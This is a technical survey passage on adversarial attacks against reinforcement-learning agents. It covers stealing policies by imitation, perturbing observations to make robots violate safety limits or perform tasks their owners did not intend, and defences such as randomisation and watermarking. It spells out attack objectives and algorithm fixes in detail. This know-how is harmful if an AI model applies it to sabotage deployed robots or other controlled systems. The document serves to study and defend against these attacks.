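The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which uses only the recordings, but the clone's mistakes accumulate. A clone that picks the wrong action 1 per cent of the time has a 0.7 per cent chance of completing 500 steps without a mistake, and each mistake can lead to situations that the recordings don't cover. More advanced methods therefore train the copy in the environment.

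Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) distinguish two goals for copying a policy in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*. Accuracy extraction aims for a copy that earns about the same return as the victim. Fidelity extraction aims for a copy that chooses the same actions, including the bad ones. They prove that a good enough imitation learning algorithm achieves both, because a copy that rarely differs from the victim can lose only a limited amount of reward. However, the proof compares the two policies on the same sequence of states, so it doesn't account for mistakes that take the copy to states outside that sequence.

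That gap is serious for a thief who wants to use the copy in place of the original, but less so for an attacker who only needs a surrogate. A copy that performs the task badly could still be a useful surrogate, because the victim does the acting and the copy only has to be accurate in the states that the victim visits.

### Two attacks on CartPole

Behzadan and Hsu tested this idea on CartPole, a simulated task in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent earns one point per step, up to 500. The victims were a DQN agent and two policy-gradient agents, PPO and A2C. The attacker recorded 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 steps of each victim's states, actions and rewards, so even the largest recording was equivalent to only ten full episodes.

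To make the copy, the attacker used deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), which trains a Q-function on the recordings by minimising

J(Q) = J_DQ(Q) + λ₁J_n(Q) + λ₂J_E(Q) + λ₃J_L2(Q)

J_DQ is the error in the Bellman equation over one step, J_n is the same kind of error over ten steps, and J_L2 penalises large weights. The λ factors set the balance between the terms. J_E does the imitating:

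J_E(Q) = max over a of [ Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a) ] − Q(s,a_E)

Here a_E is the victim's action, and the margin l is zero for that action and 0.8 for every other. Suppose the copy assigns a value of 1.0 to the victim's action and 0.5 to the alternative. The loss is max(1.0, 0.5 + 0.8) − 1.0 = 0.3, and it falls to zero only when the value of the victim's action exceeds that of the alternative by at least 0.8. After 5,000 updates on the recordings, the copy trains in the attacker's replica of the environment. It adds this experience to its replay memory without ever overwriting the recordings.

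The margin trains the copy to choose the action the victim would, but gives it much less information about the alternatives, because it lowers the scores of all of them, whether they are harmless or disastrous. With two actions this isn't a problem, because the worst action is the one the victim wouldn't take. With many actions, an attacker who relies on the copy to find the worst one may pick the wrong one.

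Behzadan and Hsu used the copies in two attacks. In the forcing attack, another DQN decides at each step whether to interfere. If it does, the victim takes the action with the lowest value according to the copy, and the attacker loses one point. At the end of the episode, the attacker receives the points that the victim failed to score. The experiment assumes that every perturbation succeeds, so the attacker never has to find one that produces the chosen action.

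The transfer attack uses FGSM with a budget of 0.01 to find a perturbation that changes the copy's action, then gives the victim the same perturbed observation. The transfer succeeds if the victim's action changes too.

| Victim | Recorded steps | Average regret (points lost) | Forced actions per episode | Successful transfers per 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5,000 | 490.73 | 7.12 | 175.11 |
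| DQN | 2,500 | 488.12 | 8.09 | 78.19 |
| DQN | 1,000 | 486.37 | 10.55 | 3.30 |
| A2C | 5,000 | 490.88 | 8.48 | 156.44 |
| A2C | 2,500 | 487.64 | 8.73 | 151.47 |
| A2C | 1,000 | 487.21 | 6.23 | 21.58 |
| PPO | 5,000 | 490.23 | 8.73 | 173.94 |
| PPO | 2,500 | 487.23 | 7.76 | 112.96 |
| PPO | 1,000 | 477.61 | 7.31 | 74.71 |

The forcing attack's regret stays between 477 and 491 in every row, with 6 to 11 forced actions, so the attack appears to need very little data. Those few actions still made up much of the episode, because a regret of 490 out of 500 means that the pole fell after about ten steps. They were about a third of the steps for the PPO agent with 1,000 recorded steps, and over nine-tenths for the A2C agent with 5,000. The attack is also a weak test of the copy, because an attacker who can force any action could topple the pole in about ten steps without a copy, by always pushing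 the cart the same way.

The number of successful transfers depends much more on the amount of recorded data. When the recording shrinks from 5,000 steps to 1,000, successful transfers against the DQN victim fall from 175 to 3.3 per 500 steps. The PPO victim is less sensitive, with 75 successful transfers even at the smallest recording size.

A real attacker would have to combine the two attacks, using perturbations to force the chosen actions. With 1,000 recorded steps of the DQN, the forcing attack needs about 11 forced actions. At a success rate of 0.7 per cent, 11 attempts produce 0.07 successes on average, so the pole would almost always stay up. With 5,000 recorded steps, seven attempts at 35 per cent produce two or three successes on average, which might or might not be enough. These estimates are rough, because transfer may be easier at some moments than at others, and a stronger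 method than FGSM would probably raise the rates. Even so, the regrets in the table assume perfect control of the victim's actions, so they do not measure the effect of an attack from 1,000 observations.

### Choosing the right kind of copy

Behzadan and Hsu used one algorithm to copy every victim. Chen and colleagues found that copying works much better when the copy is trained with the same algorithm as the victim, so their attacker first identifies that algorithm. The attacker knows nothing about the victim's network and sees only states and chosen actions.

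For each task, they trained 50 agents with each of five common algorithms and recorded the agents' actions. They then trained a recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, to identify the algorithm from 200 consecutive actions. On CartPole it was right 82 per cent of the time on average, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. It recognised agents trained with PPO 99 per cent of the time, but those trained with ACER only 54 per cent. Training 250 agents takes a lot of computation, but the attacker has to do it only once per task.

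The attacker then makes the copy with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). One network is trained to distinguish the copy's behaviour from the victim's, while the copy acts in the environment and learns to make the two indistinguishable. In the CartPole example that Chen and colleagues show, a PPO copy matched the reward of a PPO victim on the second attempt but never matched that of an ACER victim.

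The copies also behaved like their victims. For the PPO victim, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the victim's and the copy's action distributions (zero when they are identical) was below 0.05 in 97 per cent of states. Agents trained from scratch with the same algorithm often behaved differently from the victim. An attacker can therefore match the victim's behaviour more closely by copying it than by training its own agent on the same task.

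It is less clear whether copying the policy makes attacks more effective. In Pong, FGSM perturbations computed on a copy fooled the victim more often than perturbations computed on agents trained with other algorithms. The comparison did not include an agent trained from scratch with the victim's algorithm, so the benefit may have come from matching the algorithm rather than from copying behaviour. The perturbation budget of 0.15 was also large, at 150 times the change that halved returns in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

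### Copying without the environment

These attackers all need a replica of the victim's environment. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Inkawhich, Chen and Li, 2019) considers an attacker without one. In its example, a vehicle sends camera images to a remote server, which uses the policy to choose actions and sends them back. The attacker can intercept and alter the images, and may be able to listen to the other channels.

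The attacker's choice of surrogate model depends on what it can observe. If it sees the victim's actions, it trains an imitator to predict the next action. If it sees rewards but not actions, it trains a network to predict how much reward the victim will collect from each state. If it sees only images, it trains a network to predict the next image. Attacks using these surrogates significantly reduced the scores of DQN and PPO agents on Atari games.

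A network that predicts images can help to fool one that chooses actions. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that this is because related tasks require similar features. In Breakout, for example, a network has to track the ball and the paddle both to predict the next frame and to play the game. However, a surrogate that doesn't predict actions gives the attacker no way to aim for a particular action, so it is suited to disrupting the victim rather than steering it.

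*Stealthy Imitation*, an attack from 2024, removes the need for real observations as well. The attacker can send inputs to the victim and read the actions that come back, but it has no access to the environment and does not know what the victim's inputs normally look like. Random inputs would mostly train the copy on situations that never occur. A policy is harder to imitate on inputs that resemble its usual ones, so the attacker uses the difficulty of imitation as a clue to which inputs are realistic, and trains a reward model that moves its guesses towards them. The attack consistently outperformed earlier data-free methods on a range of simulated control tasks.

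A surrogate does not have to match the victim's learning method exactly, at least when the task is hard. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) tested whether attacks transfer between robot policies trained on demonstrations with different algorithms. The attacker computed a single perturbation on a simple behavioural clone and added it to every observation that another type of policy received. That policy still succeeded 99 per cent of the time at lifting an object, but only 47 per cent at the hardest of the three tasks. In most cases, transferred perturbations did more harm than random noise.

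### Turning safe demonstrations into an attack on safety

A copy predicts the victim's actions but does not identify which outcomes are unsafe. The attack of Fan and colleagues trains three models and infers both the actions and the unsafe outcomes from 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour, a task reward and an environment to practise in.

The constraint model ĉ(o′) scores how unsafe an observation looks. The attacker trains its own agent on the task and fits ĉ to give −1 to observations from the safe recordings and +1 to observations from this agent. An agent trained only to earn reward tends to break the safety rule, for example by driving too fast, so high scores mark observations that this agent reaches but the safe demonstrators do not. The attacker then trains its agent to earn reward while avoiding high scores, collects new episodes, and refits ĉ. Two rounds of 6,000 steps are enough,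 and the attacker never sees a true safety label.

The surrogate policy π̂ is the attacker's own agent after the last round. It resembles the victim only because both have learned to do the same task while avoiding similar states, whereas the copies described above learn to predict the victim's actions.

The dynamics model f(o,a) predicts the next observation from the current observation and action. The attacker fits it to the 20 recordings.

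At each step of the attack, the attacker looks for the perturbation η that maximises

ĉ( f( oₜ, π̂(oₜ + η) ) ), with no coordinate of η larger than ε

The attack runs 25 steps of PGD, each of size 0.05ε, and adds the resulting perturbation to the victim's observation. It needs no trial queries because the gradient passes only through the attacker's models.

The attacker gives the true observation oₜ to the dynamics model and the false one to the surrogate, because an observation attack changes what the policy sees but not the true state of the environment. Suppose the speed limit is 10 and a car is travelling at 9.9. At each step, the surrogate increases the car's speed by half the difference between its speed reading and 10. With a true reading, it adds 0.05 and the car reaches 9.95. If the attacker lowers the reading to 9.4, the surrogate adds 0.3 and the car reaches 10.2, above the limit.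 If the dynamics model also received the false reading, it would predict 9.7, and the attacker would reject a perturbation that works.

Fan and colleagues tested the attack on four simulated car and drone tasks and one driving simulator, each at three budgets. It caused more safety violations than every attack with the same access in 12 of the 15 conditions. In 7 of those 12, it also beat attacks that use the victim's own estimates of reward and safety cost. In one car task, safety cost rose from 0.10 to 257 at the largest budget, so the car was breaking a rule on most of its 300 steps. The three exceptions were the smallest budget in that car task and the two smaller budgets in a drone task.

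The 12 out of 15 result is limited evidence of the attack's strength, because the only other attacks with the same access were two forms of random noise. Two other comparisons are more informative, and they show that the constraint model clearly contributes to the attack. In the first, Fan and colleagues replaced the constraint model with simple measures of the distance between the predicted observation and the recorded ones, and the full attack beat the best of these in 9 of 12 conditions. In the second, they refitted the constraint model after shuffling the labels, so that it no longer separated safe observations from the others. In one drone task, using gradients from the victim itself and a budget of 0.10, the attack produced a cost of 267 with the working constraint model and an average of 84 with the shuffled versions.

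The attack was then tested on a small wheeled robot driving around an indoor track. The policy receives a compressed version of the camera image together with the robot's speed and turning rate, and the attacker perturbs these numbers. The test therefore represents an attacker who has broken into the robot's perception software. It does not show that placing objects in front of the camera could have the same effect.

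The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs, and half of the runs lasted no more than 93 of the planned 300 steps. This time, the comparison included better attacks with the same access, which used the same surrogate but simply pushed its actions as far as possible from normal. These made the robot leave the track in 10 of 25 runs. It never left the track in 5 runs with random noise of the same size or in 20 runs without an attack. With gradients from the victim's own network, the full attack succeeded in all 5 runs. The numbers are small and the researchers did not alternate the attacks within a session, but the gap between 17 of 19 and 10 of 25 is unlikely to be due to chance.

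### Randomising the victim's actions

An owner can make a policy harder to copy by making its behaviour less consistent. Behzadan and Hsu proposed constrained randomisation of policy (CRoP), in which the agent sometimes chooses at random among actions that are nearly as good as the best one. The owner sets a maximum tolerable loss Ω.

Their printed algorithm has the inequality the wrong way round. It accepts an alternative action a′ if

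Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′) ≥ Ω

where a is the best action. Suppose three actions have values of 10.0, 9.9 and 7.0, and Ω is 0.2. This rule rejects the second action, which would cost 0.1, and accepts the third, which would cost 3.0. Anyone who implements the algorithm as printed gets an agent that deliberately makes serious mistakes. Piazza and Behzadan (2021), in *Mitigation of Adversarial Policy Imitation via Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP)*, give the condition correctly, as a difference smaller than the threshold.

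If the agent deviates with probability q, the expected loss is at most qΩ per step and NqΩ over N steps. With q = 0.5 and Ω = 0.02, the expected loss over a 1,000-step episode could reach 10 points. The bound relies on accurate Q-values. Piazza and Behzadan stress that it limits the expected loss, which may differ from the actual loss.

The defence adds only modestly to the attacker's work. Piazza and Behzadan calculate that collecting t examples of the best action takes about t/(1 − q) observations, or 2t when q is 0.5. They tested CRoP on Breakout, CartPole and Space Invaders against attackers using DQfD. Copies trained on the randomised behaviour generally scored lower than ordinary copies early in training, so the defence delayed copying more than it prevented it.

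A more basic difficulty is that if an alternative action barely reduces the owner's reward, it barely reduces a copy's reward either. And when one action is much better than the rest, CRoP has no acceptable alternatives, so the victim behaves predictably. The timed attack of Lin and colleagues strikes at those moments, so the copy would be most accurate when the attacker most needs it to be.

Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, avoid part of this problem by coordinating the randomness. The owner trains several policies and picks one at random for each episode. Each policy does the task reasonably well, but an observer who pools the recordings learns a mixture that switches between them at every step. Training maximises

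E[return of the ensemble] − β · E[return of the mixture]

where β sets how much the owner will sacrifice to spoil the copy. Suppose one policy goes round an obstacle to the left and another to the right. A copy that alternates between the two may not get round it at all.

On a 10 × 10 grid with two policies and β = 0.6, the best possible agent reached the goal in 9 steps on average, the owner's agents in about 15, and a clone trained on a million steps in about 45. The defence therefore makes the owner's journeys about 70 per cent longer than the best possible. It also assumes that the attacker uses plain behavioural cloning on pooled data. An attacker who sorted the episodes by policy, or gave the copy a memory of its earlier actions, might recover the good policies. Further training in the environment could also expose the mixture's poor performance and let the copy improve on it.

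### Limiting queries

Owners of online models often limit how many queries a user can send. This can slow an attacker who has to query the victim policy directly, as in *Stealthy Imitation*, but it also restricts legitimate users. Attackers may also get around per-account limits by using many accounts. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes attackers who copy language models this way, and the same approach would work against a policy offered as an online service.

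Query limits do not help when the attacker only watches. A robot in a public place has to keep acting, and 5,000 steps of CartPole take less than two minutes of simulated time. Checking for suspicious queries also fails. Chen and colleagues point out that their attacker uses only normal states, so its queries look like ordinary use.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is a hidden pattern in a policy's behaviour that lets the owner prove where the policy came from. In *Sequential Triggers for Watermarking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019), the policy learns to respond to a secret sequence of unusual states with a particular sequence of actions. The scheme is meant for thieves who take the network itself. Chen and colleagues showed that copies trained by imitation lack the watermark. Their copies matched the watermarked agents in normal play but did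 not respond to the secret sequence, because its states never occur in normal play and the copies had no chance to learn the response.

A watermark in a policy's normal behaviour can also disappear when the policy is copied. In *Remotely Detectable Robot Policy Watermarking*, Amir, Flageat and Prorok (2025) use a secret key to generate the random noise that a policy adds to its actions. The owner can detect the watermark by comparing the key's pattern with video of the robot's movements. In simulation, detection was nearly perfect after about 1,000 actions, with no noticeable loss of performance. The method needs a policy with some randomness, and it leaves the probability of every action at each step unchanged. A copier who learns those probabilities would learn the original policy and add fresh noise, so the copy should not carry the watermark. Amir and colleagues discuss copying as a way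 to remove the watermark but did not test it. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) also hides its evidence in a random process controlled by a key. It aims to detect a service that secretly reuses the owner's model instead of training its own.

For a watermark to survive copying, the copy must learn it. *Decision Uncertainty-Oriented Watermarking (DUOW)* (2026) embeds such a mark in systems that decide which of several AI agents should handle a task. When several agents would do equally well, a secret rule influences the choice. This resembles CRoP, except that the choices follow a pattern the owner can later recognise. In one setting, the mark's detection rate on tasks the copy had not seen was 28 per cent on one benchmark and 37 per cent on another, compared with 10 and 7 per cent for an earlier scheme. The method only works when there are equally good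 options.

*FLARE* (2023) detects copies of a policy without changing the original, so the original's performance is unaffected. The owner looks for a fingerprint, a perturbation that affects the owner's policy in many different states but does not transfer to independently trained policies. A suspect policy that reacts to the fingerprint in the same way is probably a copy. To run this test, the owner must be able to feed perturbed observations to the suspect policy.

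Watermarks and fingerprints help an owner identify a stolen policy after someone has deployed it. But an attacker who wants only a surrogate can keep the copy on a private computer, where the owner cannot test it.

### Withholding or spoiling demonstrations

Withholding recordings of a policy may do little to protect it from the attack of Fan and colleagues, which starts from such recordings, and it deprives other researchers of data for training safe agents. Fan and colleagues repeated their simulated attacks with recordings of a different policy for the same task. In the median case, the safety cost was 1.03 times that with the victim's own recordings. In one car task, the attack worked only with the other policy's recordings. An owner would therefore have to keep the attacker from obtaining any safe demonstration of the task, including those made by other people.

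Publishing spoiled recordings is no more reliable. Fan and colleagues spoiled recordings by adding noise to the observations or actions, or by replacing a quarter or half of the episodes with random behaviour. In a task where a drone flies in circles, this reduced the damage from the attack in 14 of 15 conditions. It also made the recordings much less useful to honest users, since agents trained to imitate them scored between −6 and 387 instead of 740. In another drone task, at the two smaller budgets, the spoiled recordings made the attack between 2.4 and 25 times more damaging.

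## Steering a trained agent towards demonstrated behaviour

An attacker can also use demonstrations to specify what the victim should do instead of its own task. Suppose an attacker has recordings of a robot arm opening a window, and the victim is a second arm trained to close windows. The attacker alters the second arm's observations so that it opens the window instead. This is a behaviour-targeted attack. Unlike policy induction, it does not change the victim's weights.

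### From a chosen state to a chosen policy

The enchanting attack of Lin and colleagues, an early step in this direction, steers an agent to a chosen state. Its planner draws 2,000 random action sequences and keeps the 400 whose predicted outcomes are closest to an image of that state. It then draws new sequences similar to those 400 and repeats the selection for several rounds. The attacker has to supply the image and can specify only the final state, not the behaviour that leads to it.

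In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) replaced the target state with a reward chosen by the attacker. They put a second network, g, in front of a trained DQN, so that the pair computes Q(x + g(x)). They then trained the pair like a new DQN but updated only g's weights.

In the Pong experiment, the attacker's reward was one point whenever the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's side. Without an attack, eight victim agents earned about 100 of these points in 40,000 frames. Under attack, they matched DQNs trained from scratch on this goal. The attack budget allowed a typical change of about 0.017 per pixel on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is visible but would not hinder a human player.

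Tretschk and colleagues also tried forcing one action at a time, using a separate DQN to choose the action and FGSM to compute the perturbation. Against five victims trained on 80 million frames, this method forced the chosen action 86 to 95 per cent of the time and earned about as much reward as the learned attack. Against three victims trained on 200 million frames, it forced the chosen action only 49 to 61 per cent of the time and earned much less reward, while the learned attack still worked.

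Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2020), in *CopyCAT*, made Atari agents follow an entire policy supplied by the attacker. Their attack precomputes one fixed perturbation, or mask, for each action. During play, it looks up the action the target policy would take and adds the corresponding mask, which is fast enough for real-time use. It alters only the agent's observations and cannot edit the agent's internal record of earlier frames.

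Wu and colleagues describe a targeted attack that raised a DQN's score in Space Invaders almost to the average score of Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN.

Computing a mask for each action takes a lot of computation when there are many actions, and a robot arm with continuous controls has infinitely many. According to Yamabe and colleagues, all these attacks also need white-box access to the victim.

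### RAT: describing the behaviour through preferences

The attacker may not have a policy that already shows the desired behaviour. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, train one during the attack from preferences. A person compares two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. A reward model r̂ then learns to predict these choices:

P(clip A preferred to clip B) = exp(Σ r̂ over A) / [ exp(Σ r̂ over A) + exp(Σ r̂ over B) ]

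Reinforcement learning on r̂ produces the target policy, which Bai and colleagues call the intention policy, π_θ. At the same time, RAT trains an adversary ν to minimise

E[ h(s) · KL( π∘ν(·|s) ‖ π_θ(·|s) ) ]

The KL divergence measures how much two action distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. RAT also learns the weight h(s), which is larger in states that matter more to the attack's success. Minimising this expression requires gradients through the victim, so RAT is a white-box attack.

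Bai and colleagues tested the attack on eight simulated robot-arm tasks with a budget of 0.1. It succeeded between 72.5 and 97.5 per cent of the time, depending on the task, when the attacker wanted the arm to move an object to the wrong place, and between 77.5 and 99 per cent of the time when the attacker wanted it to do the opposite of its trained task.

These results required between 1,000 and 9,000 preference labels per task. In one drawer task, success fell from 97 to 66 per cent when 3,000 labels were used instead of 9,000. A program generated the labels without error from the true reward for the attacker's task. The experiments therefore don't show how well RAT would work with human labels, or for behaviour that is hard to express as a reward.

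The intention policy contributes most to the attack. Without it, the success rate on four tasks fell from 81–99 per cent to 0–22 per cent. Removing the weights h changed the success rate by at most 11 percentage points, and on one task the attack worked better without them.

RAT's success also depends on how it collects training data. In each training episode, the attacked victim acts for a random number of steps and the intention policy acts for the rest, so the adversary learns about states that the victim would rarely reach by itself. Without this mixture, the success rate on the same four tasks was between 26 and 68 per cent.

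### The Behaviour Imitation Attack

The Behaviour Imitation Attack of Yamabe and colleagues needs neither the victim's gradients nor preference labels. The attacker has recordings of a target policy π_tgt and looks for the adversary that brings the composite policy π∘ν as close to it as possible:

minimise D(π∘ν, π_tgt) over ν

where D measures the difference between two policies. Imitation learning normally solves this kind of problem by adjusting the weights of the network that chooses the actions. Here that network belongs to the victim, and the attacker can adjust only the adversary's weights θ. By the chain rule, their effect on the victim's choice of action is

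∂π(a|ŝ)/∂θ = ∂π(a|ŝ)/∂ŝ · ∂ŝ/∂θ

The first factor is the victim's sensitivity to its observation, which an attacker cannot calculate without the victim's weights. The second factor comes from the adversary's network.

Yamabe and colleagues get round this by treating the victim as part of the environment. They define a new decision process in which the adversary is the agent and its "action" is the false observation ŝ. The victim responds to ŝ and the environment responds to the victim, so the next state has probability

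p̂(s′|s,ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s′|s,a)

A reinforcement learning algorithm can learn from samples without knowing these probabilities. The attacker gets the samples by showing the victim ŝ and observing what happens. Zhang and colleagues had already used this construction for adversaries that minimise the victim's return, and Bai and colleagues state a version of it.

The new theorem supplies a reward for imitation. It applies to any measure of difference that can take the form

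D(π∘ν, π_tgt) = max over d of { E[g(d)] under π∘ν − E[f(d)] under π_tgt }

where g is concave, f is convex, and d, the discriminator, is a function of the state, action and next state. Once d is fixed at its best value d\*, the second term no longer depends on the adversary. To reduce the difference, the adversary then has to maximise the expected sum of −g(d\*), which serves as its reward.

Strictly, the reward in the new process is an average of −g(d\*) over all the actions that could have led from s to s′ after the victim saw ŝ. The attacker can't compute this average without knowing π, but the value for the action the victim took is correct on average, which is enough for reinforcement learning. In the theorem, the adversary also receives a large penalty for any false observation outside the allowed set B(s), but in practice the attack restricts the adversary to that set.

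With GAIL, the imitation method that Chen and colleagues used to copy policies, training repeats four steps:

1. The adversary reads the true state s and proposes a false observation, which the attack moves into B(s) if necessary.
2. The victim acts on the false observation, and the attacker records the true state and the action.
3. After a batch of steps, the discriminator D(s,a) learns to give values near 1 to pairs from the attacked victim and values near 0 to pairs from the demonstrations.
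4. Reinforcement learning updates the adversary with the reward −log D(s,a).

The adversary receives a reward of 0.11 for a pair that the discriminator scores at 0.9, and 2.30 for a pair scored at 0.1. A lower score means a closer match, so the adversary's reward is higher when the victim's behaviour looks more like the demonstrations.

The third step of the printed algorithm mistakenly subtracts the demonstration term, which the objective adds. A discriminator trained this way would learn to output values near 1 for every input, and the reward would disappear, so implementations of the attack should use the sign in the objective.

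A second version is for the no-box case, in which the attacker cannot see the victim's actions. Its discriminator compares pairs of consecutive states, (s,s′), so the recordings don't need to include actions either. This works well when the next state reveals which action the agent took, but should work less well when the next state depends heavily on chance.

### A worked example: the three-cell corridor

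Consider a robot in a corridor with three cells, numbered from left to right. Its policy moves right in cells 1 and 2 and left in cell 3, so it patrols the right-hand end: 2, 3, 2, 3. The attacker wants it to patrol the left-hand end: 2, 1, 2, 1. It can show the robot any cell within one of its true position. The new decision process then looks like this:

| True cell | Cell shown | Robot moves | Next cell |
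|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | Right | 2 |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | Right | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | Left | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | Right, into the wall | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | Left | 2 |

The solution is to show the robot cell 3 whenever it is in cell 2, and its true position when it is in cell 1. Starting from cell 2, the robot observes 3, 1, 3, 1 and walks 2, 1, 2, 1, with its policy unchanged.

The attack can find this solution without knowing the policy. Suppose that early in training the adversary shows cell 3 on half of the robot's visits to cell 2, and shows the true cell the rest of the time. Moves left from cell 2, right from cell 2, right from cell 1 and left from cell 3 then each make up a quarter of the data. In the demonstrations, moves left from cell 2 and right from cell 1 each make up half.

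The best discriminator outputs the attacked robot's share of each pair, which is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3 for the two pairs that occur in the demonstrations and 1 for the other two. The rewards are −log(1/3) = 1.10 and −log(1) = 0. Showing cell 3 gives a reward of 1.10 immediately and another 1.10 when the robot comes back from cell 1, while showing the true cell when the robot is in cell 2 gives 0 on both steps. The adversary therefore learns to show cell 3 every time. The state-only version gives the same rewards, because here the action can be inferred from the next cell.

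Once the robot's behaviour matches the demonstrations, the two shares are equal, so every pair receives a reward of −log(1/2) ≈ 0.69 and the discriminator can no longer distinguish a good adversary from a bad one. The theorem describes the reward for a fixed, optimal discriminator, but in practice the attack works because the discriminator and the adversary keep training in turn.

The corridor also shows the limits of the attack. To keep the robot against the left-hand wall, the attacker would have to make it move left in cell 1, but the robot moves left only when it sees cell 3, which is two cells away and outside the attacker's budget. A larger budget would solve this, but more demonstrations or longer training would not.

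### Results on robot-arm tasks

Yamabe and colleagues tested the attack on five pairs of opposite tasks in Meta-World, the same set of simulated robot-arm tasks that Bai and colleagues used. Each observation has 39 numbers and each action has four. The victims had learned one task of a pair with PPO, and the attacker wanted them to perform the other. The attacker had recordings of 20 episodes in which a fully trained policy performed the desired task.

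The attacker could change each number by up to 0.3 standard deviations. If the gripper's height had a standard deviation of 10 centimetres during training, for example, the attacker could shift that reading by up to 3 centimetres.

The table shows the average reward for the attacker's task over 50 episodes. The target policy is trained directly on that task. SA-RL, the attack from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trains an adversary on the task's true reward, which the Behaviour Imitation Attack has no access to. The last column shows how often the Behaviour Imitation Attack completed the task.

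| Attacker's task | Target policy | SA-RL | Behaviour Imitation Attack (black-box) | Step-by-step PGD | Random noise | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 4,543 | 4,505 | 3,962 | 1,666 | 947 | 72% |
| Open window | 4,508 | 506 | 566 | 515 | 322 | 12% |
| Close drawer | 4,868 | 4,658 | 4,760 | 2,891 | 1,069 | 100% |
| Open drawer | 4,713 | 1,499 | 1,556 | 953 | 841 | 0% |
| Close tap | 4,754 | 3,409 | 3,316 | 1,092 | 897 | 68% |
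| Open tap | 4,544 | 1,448 | 3,031 | 2,541 | 1,372 | 12% |
| Press handle | 4,546 | 4,625 | 4,631 | 1,994 | 1,865 | 100% |
| Pull handle | 4,442 | 3,617 | 4,268 | 2,198 | 1,426 | 100% |
| Lock door | 3,845 | 1,937 | 2,043 | 640 | 589 | 50% |
| Unlock door | 4,690 | 3,421 | 3,336 | 531 | 391 | 64% |

Results varied widely between the two window tasks. SA-RL made a window-opening arm close the window, scoring 4,505 out of a possible 4,543. The Behaviour Imitation Attack scored 3,962, or 4,036 in its state-only version. When the attacks tried to make a window-closing arm open the window, the best score was 566 out of 4,508. Missing information about the reward cannot explain this failure, because SA-RL had access to the reward and did no better.

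Average reward can make an attack look more successful than it was. Meta-World gives reward for partial progress, so the attack on the drawer-closing arm earned a third of the target policy's reward without ever opening the drawer. The attacker's scores for closing and opening the tap were similar, at 3,316 and 3,031, but the arm closed the tap 68 per cent of the time and opened it only 12 per cent of the time. A tester should therefore measure task completion as well as reward.

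Such attacks are possible despite the low scores for opening windows and drawers. RAT succeeded at least 77.5 per cent of the time in both directions on windows, and at least 85.5 per cent on drawers. But RAT had access to the victim's gradients, its victims had learned with a different algorithm, and the two papers' budgets may be in different units. The comparison can't show which of these differences mattered.

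The attack worked about as well with four demonstration episodes as with 20, although one was not enough. The quality of the demonstrations matters more than their number, because the adversary learns to imitate the demonstrated policy, including its faults. When that policy scored only 803 at closing the window, the attacked arm scored 777.

### Why choosing each perturbation separately falls short

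The step-by-step PGD attack has white-box access to the victim and can query the target policy. At each step, it searches for the false observation that brings the victim's action closest to the target policy's. It scored lower than the Behaviour Imitation Attack on all ten tasks.

Yamabe and colleagues attribute this to PGD's lack of planning. Suppose the target policy moves a robot arm straight ahead, but the allowed observations can only make the victim veer slightly left or sharply right. PGD steers it left because that is the smaller error, even if the arm then gets stuck behind an obstacle. An adversary trained over whole episodes can learn to steer it right instead.

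The PGD attack was also fairly weak. It took 30 steps of one-thirtieth of the budget each, from a single random starting point. A reading could move by the full budget only if nearly every step went in the same direction. Larger steps and several starting points might narrow the gap. Tretschk and colleagues' Pong results support the same conclusion about planning, but also show that forcing single actions can be enough against some victims.

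PGD needs no training, but it takes 37 seconds of computation per episode. The Behaviour Imitation Attack takes 6.2 hours to train on one H100 graphics processor, and then generates each false observation with a single pass through a network. Its total computing time falls below PGD's after about 600 episodes.

### Steering a victim without lowering its return

Yamabe and colleagues also tested an attack that would be harder to notice than a robot arm opening a window it should close. In this case, the owner has deliberately limited an agent's performance, as one might limit a car's speed for safety, and the attacker wants the agent to go faster. The tests used three simulated walking robots that earn reward for moving to the right.

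The behaviour-targeted imitation attack raised the three victim robots' average returns from 3,027 to 4,423, from 2,178 to 3,602 and from 1,405 to 3,198. SA-RL raised the returns more on two of the three robots. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that this is because the imitation attack keeps correcting a robot that is already moving well, which disturbs its balance.

### Recognising why an attack failed

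A failed attack may mean that the victim is robust, but there are other explanations, and a tester needs to tell them apart.

Yamabe and colleagues attribute the low scores on opening the window, opening the drawer and locking the door to a large difference between the states visited by the victim's trained behaviour and those visited by the demonstrated behaviour. This is plausible, because if the victim never gets near the demonstrated states, the discriminator can easily distinguish the two behaviours whatever the adversary does, and the reward gives the adversary little guidance. However, they do not report a measurement of the difference.

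A mixture of complete successes and complete failures is one sign of this. Yamabe and colleagues saw this mixture at small budgets when the attacker wanted the window or drawer closed, and suspect that some starting positions require actions the victim rarely takes. Testers should record the starting state of each episode, because an average hides this pattern. They can also start the simulator partway through a demonstration. If the attack can finish the task from there, the difficulty is getting the victim that far.

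**The allowed observations cannot produce the necessary actions.** The robot in cell 1 has this problem. For each state s in a demonstration, a tester with white-box access can search B(s) for an observation that makes the agent take the demonstrated action. If a thorough search finds only actions that are far from the demonstrated one, the attacker probably can't impose that action within the budget.

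Yamabe and colleagues found that large differences remained at several states when they used PGD. Raising the budget helped in most tasks, but in the drawer-opening task PGD did not improve even with a budget of 10 standard deviations. Either no observation makes that victim pull the drawer open, or PGD failed to find one. A tester should therefore repeat the search from several starting points before concluding that the victim is safe.

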